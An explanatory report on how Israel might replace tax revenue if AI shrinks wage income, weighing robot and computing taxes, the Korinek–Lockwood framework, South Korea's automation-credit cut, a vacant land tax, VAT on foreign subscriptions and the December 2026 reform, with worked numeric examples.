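Supporters of taxing automation can also argue that the present tax system favours machines over workers. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo, estimated that the United States effectively taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, compared with about 10% for equipment and software in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 reform. Employers therefore automate some jobs that people could do at a lower real cost. The paper estimated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

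The effective tax rate on a machine can be far below the official rate because companies deduct what they pay for it. Suppose a company taxed at 23% buys a machine for NIS 100,000 and deducts the whole price at once. The deduction saves it NIS 23,000 in tax, so its net outlay is NIS 77,000. If the machine brings in NIS 110,000 a year later, the company keeps NIS 84,700 after tax, a return of 10%, which is the same as it would have earned with no tax. Spreading the deduction over several years raises the effective rate, while also deducting interest on a loan can push it below zero.

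A robot tax can make the economy more efficient if the tax system already favours machines over workers, because it offsets part of that bias. If the system taxed both alike, a robot tax would cause the waste that Diamond and Mirrlees warned about. The state can also reduce the bias by cutting taxes on work, without a new tax on machines.

There is no known estimate of this kind for Israel, but AI subscriptions very probably have such an advantage. The programmer in the earlier examples costs an employer NIS 500,000 a year, of which NIS 168,000 is labour tax, so the work itself costs NIS 332,000. An employer can deduct a foreign AI subscription like a salary, but nobody pays Israeli labour tax on it. An AI service priced between NIS 332,000 and NIS 500,000, such as the so-so service at NIS 400,000, therefore replaces the programmer only because of the tax. The true range is somewhat narrower,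 because national insurance payments entitle the programmer to some benefits.

Other Israeli rules are more neutral or favour human workers. Technology companies that qualify for reduced tax rates pay the same rate on their profit whether engineers or AI agents did the work. The new research credits cover a share of research costs, which in Israel are largely engineers' pay.

South Korea could reduce its bias towards robots by trimming a tax credit, but Israel has no special relief for AI subscriptions to abolish. It would have to either tax the subscriptions, which raises problems of definition and avoidance, or tax salaries less. The December tax plan would lower taxes on salaries, mainly for higher earners, who include many of the programmers that AI agents could replace.

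### Which taxes could replace taxes on work

If AI greatly reduces wages, the state will need other revenue whether or not the tax system is neutral. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) works out how the best mix of taxes would change as machines took over more of the economy.

| Type of economy | Taxes on labour | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
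| Today's economy | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| Little paid work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| Autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

At a given rate, labour taxes raise a smaller share of national income when workers earn a smaller share of it. In the made-up economy used earlier, workers earned 60% of national income, so a 30% tax on their earnings raised 18% of it. If their share fell to 10%, the same rate would raise 3%, and even a 50% rate would raise only 5%.

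Korinek and Lockwood would turn to taxing consumption because such a tax falls on spending from every source, including wealth people already own, without discouraging saving. Under a 25% tax added to prices, NIS 100 buys goods worth NIS 80 before tax. Someone who saves the NIS 100 for a year at 5% interest can buy goods worth NIS 84, or 5% more. A 25% tax on the interest would instead cut that gain to 3.75%.

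This is why they would tax a household's chatbot but not a factory's AI. The chatbot is consumption, like a film or a meal. The factory's AI and the computers behind it are productive capital, and a tax on them lowers the return on building more, so companies would invest less and the economy would produce less for the state to tax later.

They also see less reason to tax all purchases at one rate once there is little work left for taxes to discourage. The state could tax digital services, which it can monitor easily, at a higher rate than goods that people can sell off the books. That would allow a special tax on households' use of AI, which the ministry's blanket rejection appears to rule out.

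Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly only in the last situation in the table. There, autonomous AI systems might run companies and reinvest nearly everything in data centres and power plants, leaving little for people to consume. Such a company could report almost no profit and pay almost no tax. They compare the problem to harvesting, in which the state takes part of the growing stock for people and leaves the rest to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4%.

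If AI capital were worth NIS 1,000 billion and grew by 10% a year, a 4% tax would give people NIS 40 billion and leave the stock growing by 6%. If people were more impatient, they would take more now and have a smaller stock later. A company would owe this tax every year, but would pay the robot taxes discussed above only when it bought the machine.

The model treats the world as one economy, so it offers little guidance to a small country when most AI capital is in the United States. Israel could tax only the computers within its borders, and a yearly tax of 4% would give companies a strong reason to build them elsewhere.

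Korinek and Lockwood also suggest a public fund that buys shares in AI companies. It could earn large returns if AI transforms the economy, or modest ones if it does not. This suits Israel better because an Israeli fund could own part of American companies whose profits Israel cannot tax. But the fund would need money up front and could lose some of it if the shares fell.

Korinek holds an unpaid position on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which would benefit if governments left computing untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood disclose this in their summary of the paper and state that Anthropic had no input into the work and no right to review it. Their advice for the near future follows from standard tax theory, and their 4% tax would be expensive for companies like Anthropic, so Korinek's position is not a strong reason to discount their conclusions. A more serious limitation is that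 they consider taxes only as a way to raise money. They leave out taxes meant to slow AI down or steer it towards helping workers, the goals some supporters of a tax on computing care about most.

### What happened when tax relief for automation changed

South Korea's 2017 reform is the closest real test of a robot tax. Starting in 2018, it cut the tax credit for automation equipment from 5% to 3% of the purchase price for medium-sized companies and from 3% to 1% for large ones, while small companies kept 7%. A medium-sized company that spent $100,000 on a robot then paid $2,000 more in tax.

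*Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) includes a study of this reform that Braun wrote with four co-authors. They compared robot installations in South Korean industries with those in the same industries in Japan between 2014 and 2021. They also compared South Korean companies that lost part of the credit with similar companies that did not.

Installations in South Korea fell by about 30% relative to Japan. Affected companies also invested less overall, by about 3% of their total assets a year, or about 5% for those with little access to finance.

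On average, the reform had no significant effect on employment. Companies with easier access to finance employed about 4% more people, but their wage bills did not rise significantly, which suggests that the additional jobs were mostly low-paid. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, an earlier version by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), reported in its abstract that affected firms increased employment, without limiting the result to those with easier access to finance. A 2024 study of the same reform by Kang and colleagues, which Braun cites, found 3.8% more employment at companies in one range of revenue, along with lower earnings per worker.

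These results suggest that a robot tax would not restore a finance ministry's income tax revenue. Nearly half of Israeli workers earn too little to owe income tax, so additional low-paid jobs might bring in none.

The companies with easier access to finance also improved their sales and profits. Braun and her co-authors conclude that the credit had encouraged them to buy too many robots. That is a good argument for ending automation subsidies, but it does not show that a country without them should tax automation.

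A 30% fall is a very large response to a price increase of about 2%, so the reform may not have been the only cause. A second statistical method also estimated a fall but was too imprecise to confirm it. South Korea's new government changed several other taxes at the same time and made a similar cut to the credit for safety equipment. The company data did not record robot purchases, so the researchers used total investment in fixed assets. Factory robots also differ from AI in an important way, because a company cannot rent a welding robot abroad and use it over the internet.

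Evidence from Japan supports the finding that taxes affect how many robots companies buy. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, find that companies eligible for a tax credit on productive equipment adopted more robots.

No known tax on AI exists anywhere, so researchers can only study what happens when companies adopt it. Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, find that South Korean companies that adopted AI employed more people and became more productive, while the labour share fell. If AI caused these changes, it would be good for jobs but could still reduce revenue for a state that taxes wages more heavily than profits. However, growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI, in which case the hiring had other causes.

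Whole economies have shown no such clear fall in the labour share. Bastani and Waldenström find that it was fairly stable in most OECD countries between 1995 and 2021, although it declined in the United States and appears to have risen in France, Italy and the United Kingdom. They also cite a study of 14 European countries in which robots had only a minimal effect on income inequality between 2006 and 2018, partly because taxes and benefits cushioned households. These figures show that automation does not always shrink the labour share, but they predate companies' widespread use of generative AI.

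### Using a tax to slow job losses

A tax on AI might also help by delaying job losses, which would give people time to find other work. International Monetary Fund staff advised against special taxes on AI in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024), mainly because such taxes would hold back productivity. The same note urged governments to reconsider tax incentives that encourage companies to replace workers quickly. The IMF staff therefore made much the same distinction as Acemoglu and his co-authors, between removing a tax bias towards replacing workers and adding a tax on AI. But whether to tax AI was still under debate at the IMF's October 2026 meetings.

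The value of a delay depends on how long people stay out of work. Suppose an Israeli-owned company can replace each programmer with a foreign AI service that costs NIS 100,000 a year, and each programmer's next job is worth NIS 336,000 a year to the economy. Replacing everyone at once brings the savings sooner, but thousands of people then compete for the same vacancies. A tax might spread the replacements over four years, with a quarter of the programmers leaving at the start of each year. The table shows the country's average gain per programmer over those four years, compared with not using AI.

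| Speed of replacement | Time out of work | Average gain per programmer (NIS) |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4 months | 832,000 |
| All at once | 1 year | 608,000 |
| All at once | 2 years | 272,000 |
| Spread over four years | 4 months | 478,000 |

With these numbers, the delay is worthwhile only if replacing the programmers all at once would keep them out of work for about 17 months or more. The calculation counts only money. Long unemployment can also damage people's health and skills, so a government might reasonably accept a delay even if the programmers would be out of work for less time than that.

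The result changes if a foreign parent company keeps the savings. Israel then loses whenever a programmer moves to a lower-paid job, even if the move is quick, so a delay helps from the start. But the parent can respond to the tax by moving the whole research centre out of Israel.

### If AI displaced workers much faster

The ministry has a good case for its recommendation if displaced workers find jobs within a few months. The Diamond–Mirrlees theorem and the small gains in the robot-tax models both suggest that, in that case, a tax on business AI would waste resources for a small benefit. The South Korean results also suggest that such a tax might not bring back well-paid jobs.

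Much faster displacement would weaken the case against taxing AI, most of all for mid-career workers. Rebelo and colleagues' temporary tax is meant to help workers who cannot retrain, and there would be many more of them. The argument for a tax would be stronger if AI mainly replaced low-paid office staff than if it replaced programmers, because a tax would help the state redistribute only if it narrowed pay gaps. The models do not show how high the tax should be in such a crisis, since they assume that people who lose one job can find another at a lower wage.

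If wages fell rapidly, Korinek and Lockwood would move faster towards taxes on consumption, including households' use of AI, but would not tax computing for that reason alone. They would tax AI capital only if autonomous systems also absorbed much of what the economy produced, and mass unemployment could arrive long before that.

The ministry could therefore track how many people in exposed occupations lose their jobs and also how long they stay out of work. If they began to stay out for years instead of months, slowing AI down could be worth the lost productivity. Israel would still need other countries to slow AI down too, because an exporter that automated more slowly than its foreign rivals could lose its customers, and its programmers would then lose their jobs anyway.

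## Choosing what to tax instead

If wages bring in less tax and the state does not tax AI, it must raise the money elsewhere. Press accounts of the staff paper give no revenue figures for any of its alternatives, such as taxes on vacant land and data-centre energy. The few official estimates come from other plans, which the same officials drew up mainly to pay for defence and contain the deficit.

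### A yearly tax on vacant land

Abramzon had already worked on this tax for well over a year. He chaired a government team whose report, *הצוות לבחינת הטלת מס רכוש על מקרקעין פנויים* (2025) ("The team examining a property tax on vacant land"), recommended it, although the Housing Ministry's director general dissented.

The tax would revive an earlier one. Israel's 1961 property tax law covered homes, business premises, stock and vehicles as well as land. In 1981 the Knesset dropped most of these because the tax on homes was hard to collect and raised little money. It kept the tax on land, which gave owners a reason to build. Exemptions then multiplied. Owners of land earmarked for farming did not have to prove that anyone farmed it, and families who had held a plot since before 1948 could deduct part of its value. By the late 1990s the tax had a narrow base and a poor reputation, and a public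 committee advised replacing it with a tax on land sales. The state cut the rate to zero in 2000, and by 2008 it had also abolished the tax on land sales. Abramzon's team concluded that the tax burden had since shifted to income and consumption.

The team wanted the tax back mainly because of the lasting cost of the war. It also argued that taxing property harms growth less than taxing income, company profits or spending, and said economists widely agree. People can work less and companies can move, but the supply of land stays the same. The OECD has recommended the tax to Israel since 2021.

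A draft law for the 2026 budget set the tax on vacant land at 1.5% of market value a year, according to S. Horowitz. Land would count as vacant if buildings used less than 10% of the permitted building rights. *An extra NIS 10B*, in The Jerusalem Post, reported that the Tax Authority was still preparing the tax in November 2026, now at a rate between 1.5% and 2.5%.

Take a plot worth NIS 4 million on which the owner may build 1,000 square metres.

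| | Rate of 1.5% | Rate of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax a year | NIS 60,000 | NIS 100,000 |
| Tax over five years, if the value stays the same | NIS 300,000 | NIS 500,000 |
| Tax a year if a missing road lowers the value to NIS 2.5 million | NIS 37,500 | NIS 62,500 |
| Years for a 100-square-metre shed costing NIS 200,000 to pay for itself | 3.3 | 2 |

At the lower rate, a buyer who expects to wait five years before building will offer roughly NIS 300,000 less for the plot. Whoever owns the land when the law passes therefore bears most of the tax, even if they sell soon afterwards.

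S. Horowitz objects that the draft gave no relief to owners who cannot build because of planning rules or missing infrastructure. The team answers that such obstacles lower the land's market value, and with it the tax. That is true, but the owner of the plot without a road still has to pay NIS 37,500 a year and cannot build, which is what the tax is meant to encourage.

An owner could avoid the tax on vacant land by building a shed that uses 10% of the plot's building rights, because under the draft the plot would no longer count as vacant. The owner would then owe municipal tax on the shed. The government also excluded farmland from the start, which gives owners the same reason they had in the 1990s to claim that a plot is farmland.

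Owners can also understate their land's value, because the draft relied on them to assess it themselves. An owner who values the NIS 4 million plot at NIS 3 million saves NIS 15,000 a year at the lower rate. The draft allowed a penalty of up to 30%. If that means 30% of the missing tax, or NIS 4,500, understating the value saves money on average unless the Tax Authority catches more than three in four of the owners who do it.

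The Tax Authority expects the land tax and a new way of collecting VAT to raise about NIS 10 billion a year in total. It attributes NIS 7.5 billion of that to the VAT change, which leaves roughly NIS 2.5 billion for the land tax. At the proposed rates, that implies taxable land worth between NIS 100 billion and NIS 167 billion.

Land cannot move to the United States, but its price depends on what people earn. If AI cut programmers' pay, they would bid less for homes and their employers would need fewer offices. Higher profits could raise land prices if company owners invested their gains in property. The tax base is also designed to shrink, since owners stop paying the tax once they build. The country gains housing, but the yearly tax on buildings goes to municipalities rather than the national government.

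### Profits that owners leave in their companies

A closely held company now pays an annual charge of 2% on excess undistributed profits, which comes to NIS 200,000 on NIS 10 million. If it distributes that NIS 10 million as dividends taxed at 25%, the state collects NIS 2.5 million at once.

Much of this is tax the state would have collected later anyway. If the company invested the NIS 10 million and it grew to NIS 12 million, the eventual tax on the dividend would rise to NIS 3 million. A rush of dividends can cover a shortfall in one year's budget, but the following year the state collects tax only on new profits. The lasting gain comes from owners who would otherwise never have paid, for instance because they moved abroad before taking the money out.

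The ministry has given no known estimate of how much revenue further pressure would raise. The people who pay, owners of family firms and one-person companies, could shrink the excess by having the company buy assets that it can present as necessary for the business. They could also pay themselves larger salaries, but the state would tax those as income from work.

This base should grow if the labour share falls, because the wages employers stop paying become profit. An accounting practice that replaces half its staff with AI would have more profit to distribute, and its Israeli partners would owe tax on it. The pressure would not affect a multinational's research centre, because its profit belongs to a foreign parent.

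### Subscriptions from abroad and luxury goods

Israeli households pay VAT on subscriptions to Israeli streaming services but not on Netflix. The committee behind the December reform wants foreign providers to collect the tax from Israeli customers. The Jerusalem Post's *Finance Ministry panel proposes ending tax credits for parents and women* lists Netflix, Spotify, ChatGPT subscriptions, apps and computer games among the covered services. A subscription that costs NIS 70 a month would rise to NIS 82.60 if the provider passed on the whole tax.

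Officials have not published a separate revenue estimate for digital services. They expect the reform's VAT measures, including those on fruit and vegetables, Eilat, tourists and cheap parcels from abroad, to raise a total of NIS 13.2 billion a year. As a rough guide, if two million households each spent NIS 100 a month on foreign digital services, VAT at 18% would raise NIS 432 million a year.

Large providers are likely to comply, since they already collect such taxes in other countries. A small app developer overseas may never register, and the Tax Authority has little power over a company with no office or bank account in Israel. Some customers will give a foreign address to avoid the tax. Freelancers can avoid it more easily by putting the family's ChatGPT subscription through the business and reclaiming the VAT.

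The tax base would probably hold up in the first years of a falling labour share, because people would keep spending from savings, benefits and profits. It would be less secure if many people lost their jobs, since subscriptions are relatively easy to cancel. Korinek and Lockwood warn that in the long run, machines that can do nearly all valuable work might erode both wages and human consumption as tax bases.

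The proposal on luxury goods is the vaguest. The press has reported neither a list of goods nor a rate, and there is no known revenue estimate. An extra 10% tax on a watch priced at NIS 50,000 would cost the buyer NIS 5,000, which would be a good reason to buy it abroad. Cars are harder to bring into the country undeclared, so a tax that raised substantial revenue would probably fall largely on them. A 10% tax would need NIS 7.6 billion of luxury purchases a year to raise NIS 760 million, the illustrative loss from 10,000 programmers in long-term unemployment. The base might grow if AI concentrated income in fewer hands. But well-paid programmers buy expensive cars too, so if they lost their jobs, the state would lose some of the luxury tax revenue as well as their income tax.

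### When a charge on data centres becomes a tax on computing

Charges on data centres' land and energy would make computing in Israel more expensive, as would the tax on computing that the paper rejects. But the charges could have a different purpose from the tax, and their details would show whether they do.

Suppose a company wants to open a 50-megawatt data centre where the grid is full, and the new lines and substation would cost NIS 200 million. If the company does not pay for them, other customers will, through their electricity bills. A connection charge of NIS 200 million would therefore be fair, and a factory that needed the same power in the same place should pay it too. The charge also gives the company a reason to build where the grid has room, since it would avoid the charge there.

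If the state instead charged data centres 10 agorot (NIS 0.10) per kilowatt-hour, the same site, running constantly and using 438 million kilowatt-hours a year, would pay NIS 43.8 million annually. In less than five years it would have paid more than the full cost of its connection, and the charge would continue. The factory would owe nothing. The company could not reduce its bill by moving to a place with spare power or by shifting work to the night. The charge would therefore be a tax on computing, measured by electricity use, much like the American bill that would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour.

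Economists who oppose taxing inputs generally accept charges for harm to other people. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) include harmful side effects among the public's concerns about AI. Their employer, an American research group called the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), does not endorse a single AI tax, but ITEP (2026) offers taxes on some of AI's specific harms as one option for Congress. Such a charge makes sense whether or not anyone loses a job, so a fall in tax from wages would not give the ministry a reason to raise it unless the harm had also grown.

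Auctions are a simpler tool for land. The state owns most of the land in Israel, and when it auctions a site, the price already reflects how scarce such sites are. An extra yearly charge on a site only because it holds servers would be hard to justify as payment for the land.

The revenue would be modest. Data centres drawing 500 megawatts around the clock would pay NIS 438 million a year at 10 agorot per kilowatt-hour. The charge would add less than 2% to the price of renting the chip in the earlier example, so few companies would leave because of it alone. The tax base would grow with local computing, though companies can build their next data centre in another country.

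### What the estimates add up to

| Alternative | Official estimate (NIS a year) | Its base if the labour share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant land | About 2.5 billion, by subtraction | Uncertain, and shrinks as owners build |
| Undistributed profits | None known | Grows with the profits of Israeli-owned companies |
| VAT on foreign digital services | No separate figure, part of 13.2 billion | Holds while households keep spending |
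| Luxury goods | None known | May grow if income becomes more concentrated |
| Data-centre land and energy | None known | Grows with local computing, which can move |

Only the land tax has a usable revenue figure, NIS 2.5 billion. That is more than three times the NIS 760 million the state would lose in the illustrative case of 10,000 lost jobs, and would cover the loss from about 33,000 programmers in long-term unemployment. If employers also passed all their savings on to foreign customers, each lost job would cost the state NIS 168,000, and the same revenue would cover about 15,000 programmers.

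The alternatives look weaker if pay falls broadly as a share of national income. In the made-up economy used earlier, a five-point fall in the labour share cost the state 0.5% of national income. Israel's economy is worth about NIS 2,000 billion, so a similar fall would cost the state around NIS 10 billion a year, four times the expected revenue from land. Land and the whole VAT package together would raise NIS 15.7 billion, enough to cover the loss. But most of the VAT package has nothing to do with AI, and the committee that proposed it has other uses for the money.

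### Which capital the ministry means

The shift towards taxing capital that Zagrizak describes fits with internationally normal company taxes once capital is divided by how easily it can leave.

| Kind of capital | How easily it can leave | What the ministry would do |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant land | It cannot | Tax it every year |
| Profits inside closely held Israeli companies | Only if the owner emigrates or restructures | Press owners to pay them out |
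| Multinationals' profits and intellectual property | Easily | Keep to the international norm |
| Data centres | Easily before construction | Perhaps charge for land and energy, but not for computing |

The ministry also distinguishes between taxing a company and taxing its owners. For every NIS 100 of pre-tax profit at an Israeli-owned company, the ministry would leave the NIS 23 in company tax unchanged and try to collect the owners' NIS 19.25 in dividend tax sooner. A company deciding where to operate mostly considers company tax, but an owner who lives in Israel owes tax on dividends wherever the company is.

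Shay Aharonovich, the head of the Tax Authority, was more frank about the land tax. In Globes' *Tax chief* (2026), he called it "a form of wealth tax" and said he was looking for alternatives to raising VAT, company tax and the top rates of income tax.

The drawback is that the ministry would tax least the capital most likely to gain from AI. An empty plot near Netanya does not become more profitable when a chip designer uses AI agents. The gains go first to the companies that own models, chips and software, and most of these companies are abroad. Israelis who hold shares in them owe tax when they sell at a profit. A higher rate on those profits would track AI earnings more closely than a land tax, and shareholders could not avoid it just by buying foreign shares. The known accounts of the staff paper do not mention such an increase.

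### The Tax Authority's plan in November

The land tax was part of a plan that Aharonovich partly revealed at a contractors' conference in Eilat. The larger part would change how the state collects VAT. Businesses now charge customers VAT and settle with the Tax Authority later. Under the plan, the 18% VAT would go straight to the Tax Authority at the moment of payment, and the business would deduct it from what it owes.

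The aim is to stop fictitious invoices. In a typical fraud, a company buys a fake invoice for NIS 100,000 of undelivered supplies and reclaims NIS 18,000 in VAT that nobody paid. If the state refunds only VAT it has already received, the fake invoice is worthless. The expected NIS 7.5 billion would come from people who already owe the tax, so it would be the least burdensome source of revenue in any of these plans. It is also less certain than revenue from a higher rate, because it depends on how much fraud exists and how quickly fraudsters find another method.

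The Tax Authority separately recommended a levy on flights of up to NIS 274 per passenger, which would raise NIS 1.1 billion a year. The Jerusalem Post's *Finance Ministry austerity plan revealed*, published a day after the newspaper's report on the wider plan, quoted officials who dismissed a tax on outbound flights as unrealistic. They viewed taxing rent from the first shekel more favorably, which would raise about NIS 1 billion.

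Aharonovich said the state needed about NIS 40 billion for the coming year beyond its existing budget and the revenue from economic growth. The main plan would supply a quarter of that. His explanation to Globes, which did not mention AI, was that the defence budget had at least doubled since before October 2023 and would not shrink under any government.

### The reform of 8 December

The wider reform came from the "Committee of Three", which Abramzon, Aharonovich and Frozenfar set up on their own initiative, without a cabinet decision. In late November, Lior's *תוכנית האוצר לגביית מס של 40 מיליארד שקל* (2026) ("The Treasury's plan to collect 40 billion shekels in tax") reported that the measures together could raise about 2% of GDP, or NIS 40 billion a year. One of the committee's eight teams, which dealt with taxing individuals' income from work, produced the report of 8 December, which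 would end NIS 30 billion of exemptions in exchange for lower income tax.

| Who | What would change |
|---|---|
| Low earners | Pay NIS 266 more a month on average |
| High earners | Pay about NIS 2,650 less a month on average |
| Parents of children aged 13 to 18 | Lose credit points worth NIS 242 a month each |
| Residents of more than 400 towns and villages | Lose local income tax relief |
| Combat reservists and recent graduates | Lose their special credit points |
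| Gamblers | Pay 35% on all winnings |

The first two figures, from The Jerusalem Post, leave out the rise in prices. A family that spends NIS 800 a month on fruit and vegetables would pay up to NIS 144 more once VAT applied. Bar Lavi wrote in *מהפכת המס של האוצר* ("The Treasury's tax revolution", Globes, 2026) that the reform would increase the burden on hundreds of thousands of Israelis while lowering taxes for people with high incomes.

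The committee's defence is that the present burden is lopsided. The best-paid fifth of workers pay about 90% of income tax. At a salary of around NIS 19,000 a month, income tax, national insurance and health tax already take 43% of every additional shekel. Globes reports that tax breaks have grown from NIS 9 billion in 2011 to NIS 27.5 billion, and the committee says they mostly help high earners. Many low earners gain nothing from credit points because they owe no income tax to begin with. That is a reasonable argument for cutting the tax breaks, but not for returning most of the savings to high earners.

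They may also have to wait for their tax cut, which depends on the defence budget. Aharonovich had said in November that he foresaw no tax cuts in 2027. If the government abolished the exemptions first, low earners would pay more immediately, and high earners might get no tax cut for years.

Lior reports that the reform would cut the marginal rate for the top fifth by about 10 percentage points. If that applied to all pay above NIS 19,000 a month, the programmer on NIS 35,000 would save NIS 1,600 a month, or NIS 19,200 a year. The state's loss from 10,000 programmers replaced by AI and in long unemployment would then fall from NIS 760 million to NIS 568 million, but the state would also collect NIS 19,200 a year less from every similar programmer who kept a job.

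The stated reasons for the reform are defence spending, the deficit, weak incentives to work and a tax system full of exceptions. No known account of the reform gives AI as a reason, and the only reported measure involving AI would tax ChatGPT subscriptions. The reform still moves in the direction the staff paper recommends, because it would reduce the share of state revenue that comes from direct taxes. That share has risen from half in 2010 to 60% now.

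That overlap can count in the paper's favour. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation argues in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* that some changes, including a shift towards taxing consumption, make sense whatever effects AI has. A land tax and VAT on Netflix would not become mistakes if AI never caused the feared job losses. But the ministry wanted most of these measures before it studied AI, so their inclusion in the paper is weak evidence that they suit the problem especially well.

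The Knesset may not pass the VAT measures. Governments have shelved plans to charge VAT on fruit and vegetables and in Eilat before, and in November officials did not expect a sweeping end to VAT exemptions to pass. If the exemptions stay, the committee says, the government will have to raise VAT to 19% or even 20% within the coming year. Each percentage point would raise NIS 8.5 billion according to Lior and about NIS 9 billion according to The Jerusalem Post, so an increase of roughly a point and a half would raise as much as all the VAT measures. It would be simpler to collect and would leave every exemption in place.

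### A heavier burden or a different one

The full headline of Sapir's column asks whether increasing the tax burden is the solution to AI's effects on the tax system. There is good reason to question this, since the tax burden is already unusually high for Israel, and new taxes on spending will add to the hardship of people who lose their jobs to AI. A government could also spend less or try to help displaced workers return to work sooner.

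The ministry has not replied in public, but the paper suggests its likely answer. The paper proposes other taxes to replace lost revenue from wages, so the total need not rise. If the labour share fell and the state collected NIS 10 billion less from work and NIS 10 billion more from land and consumption, the total tax burden would stay the same.

The timing makes that answer harder to accept. The government needs money for defence now, while the loss of wage taxes is still a forecast. If it introduces the land tax and widens VAT in the 2027 budget, the tax burden will rise before AI starts to reduce income tax revenue, and the new revenue will already be committed by then. The ministry would then need further alternatives, most obviously a higher rate of VAT and higher taxes on gains from shares.
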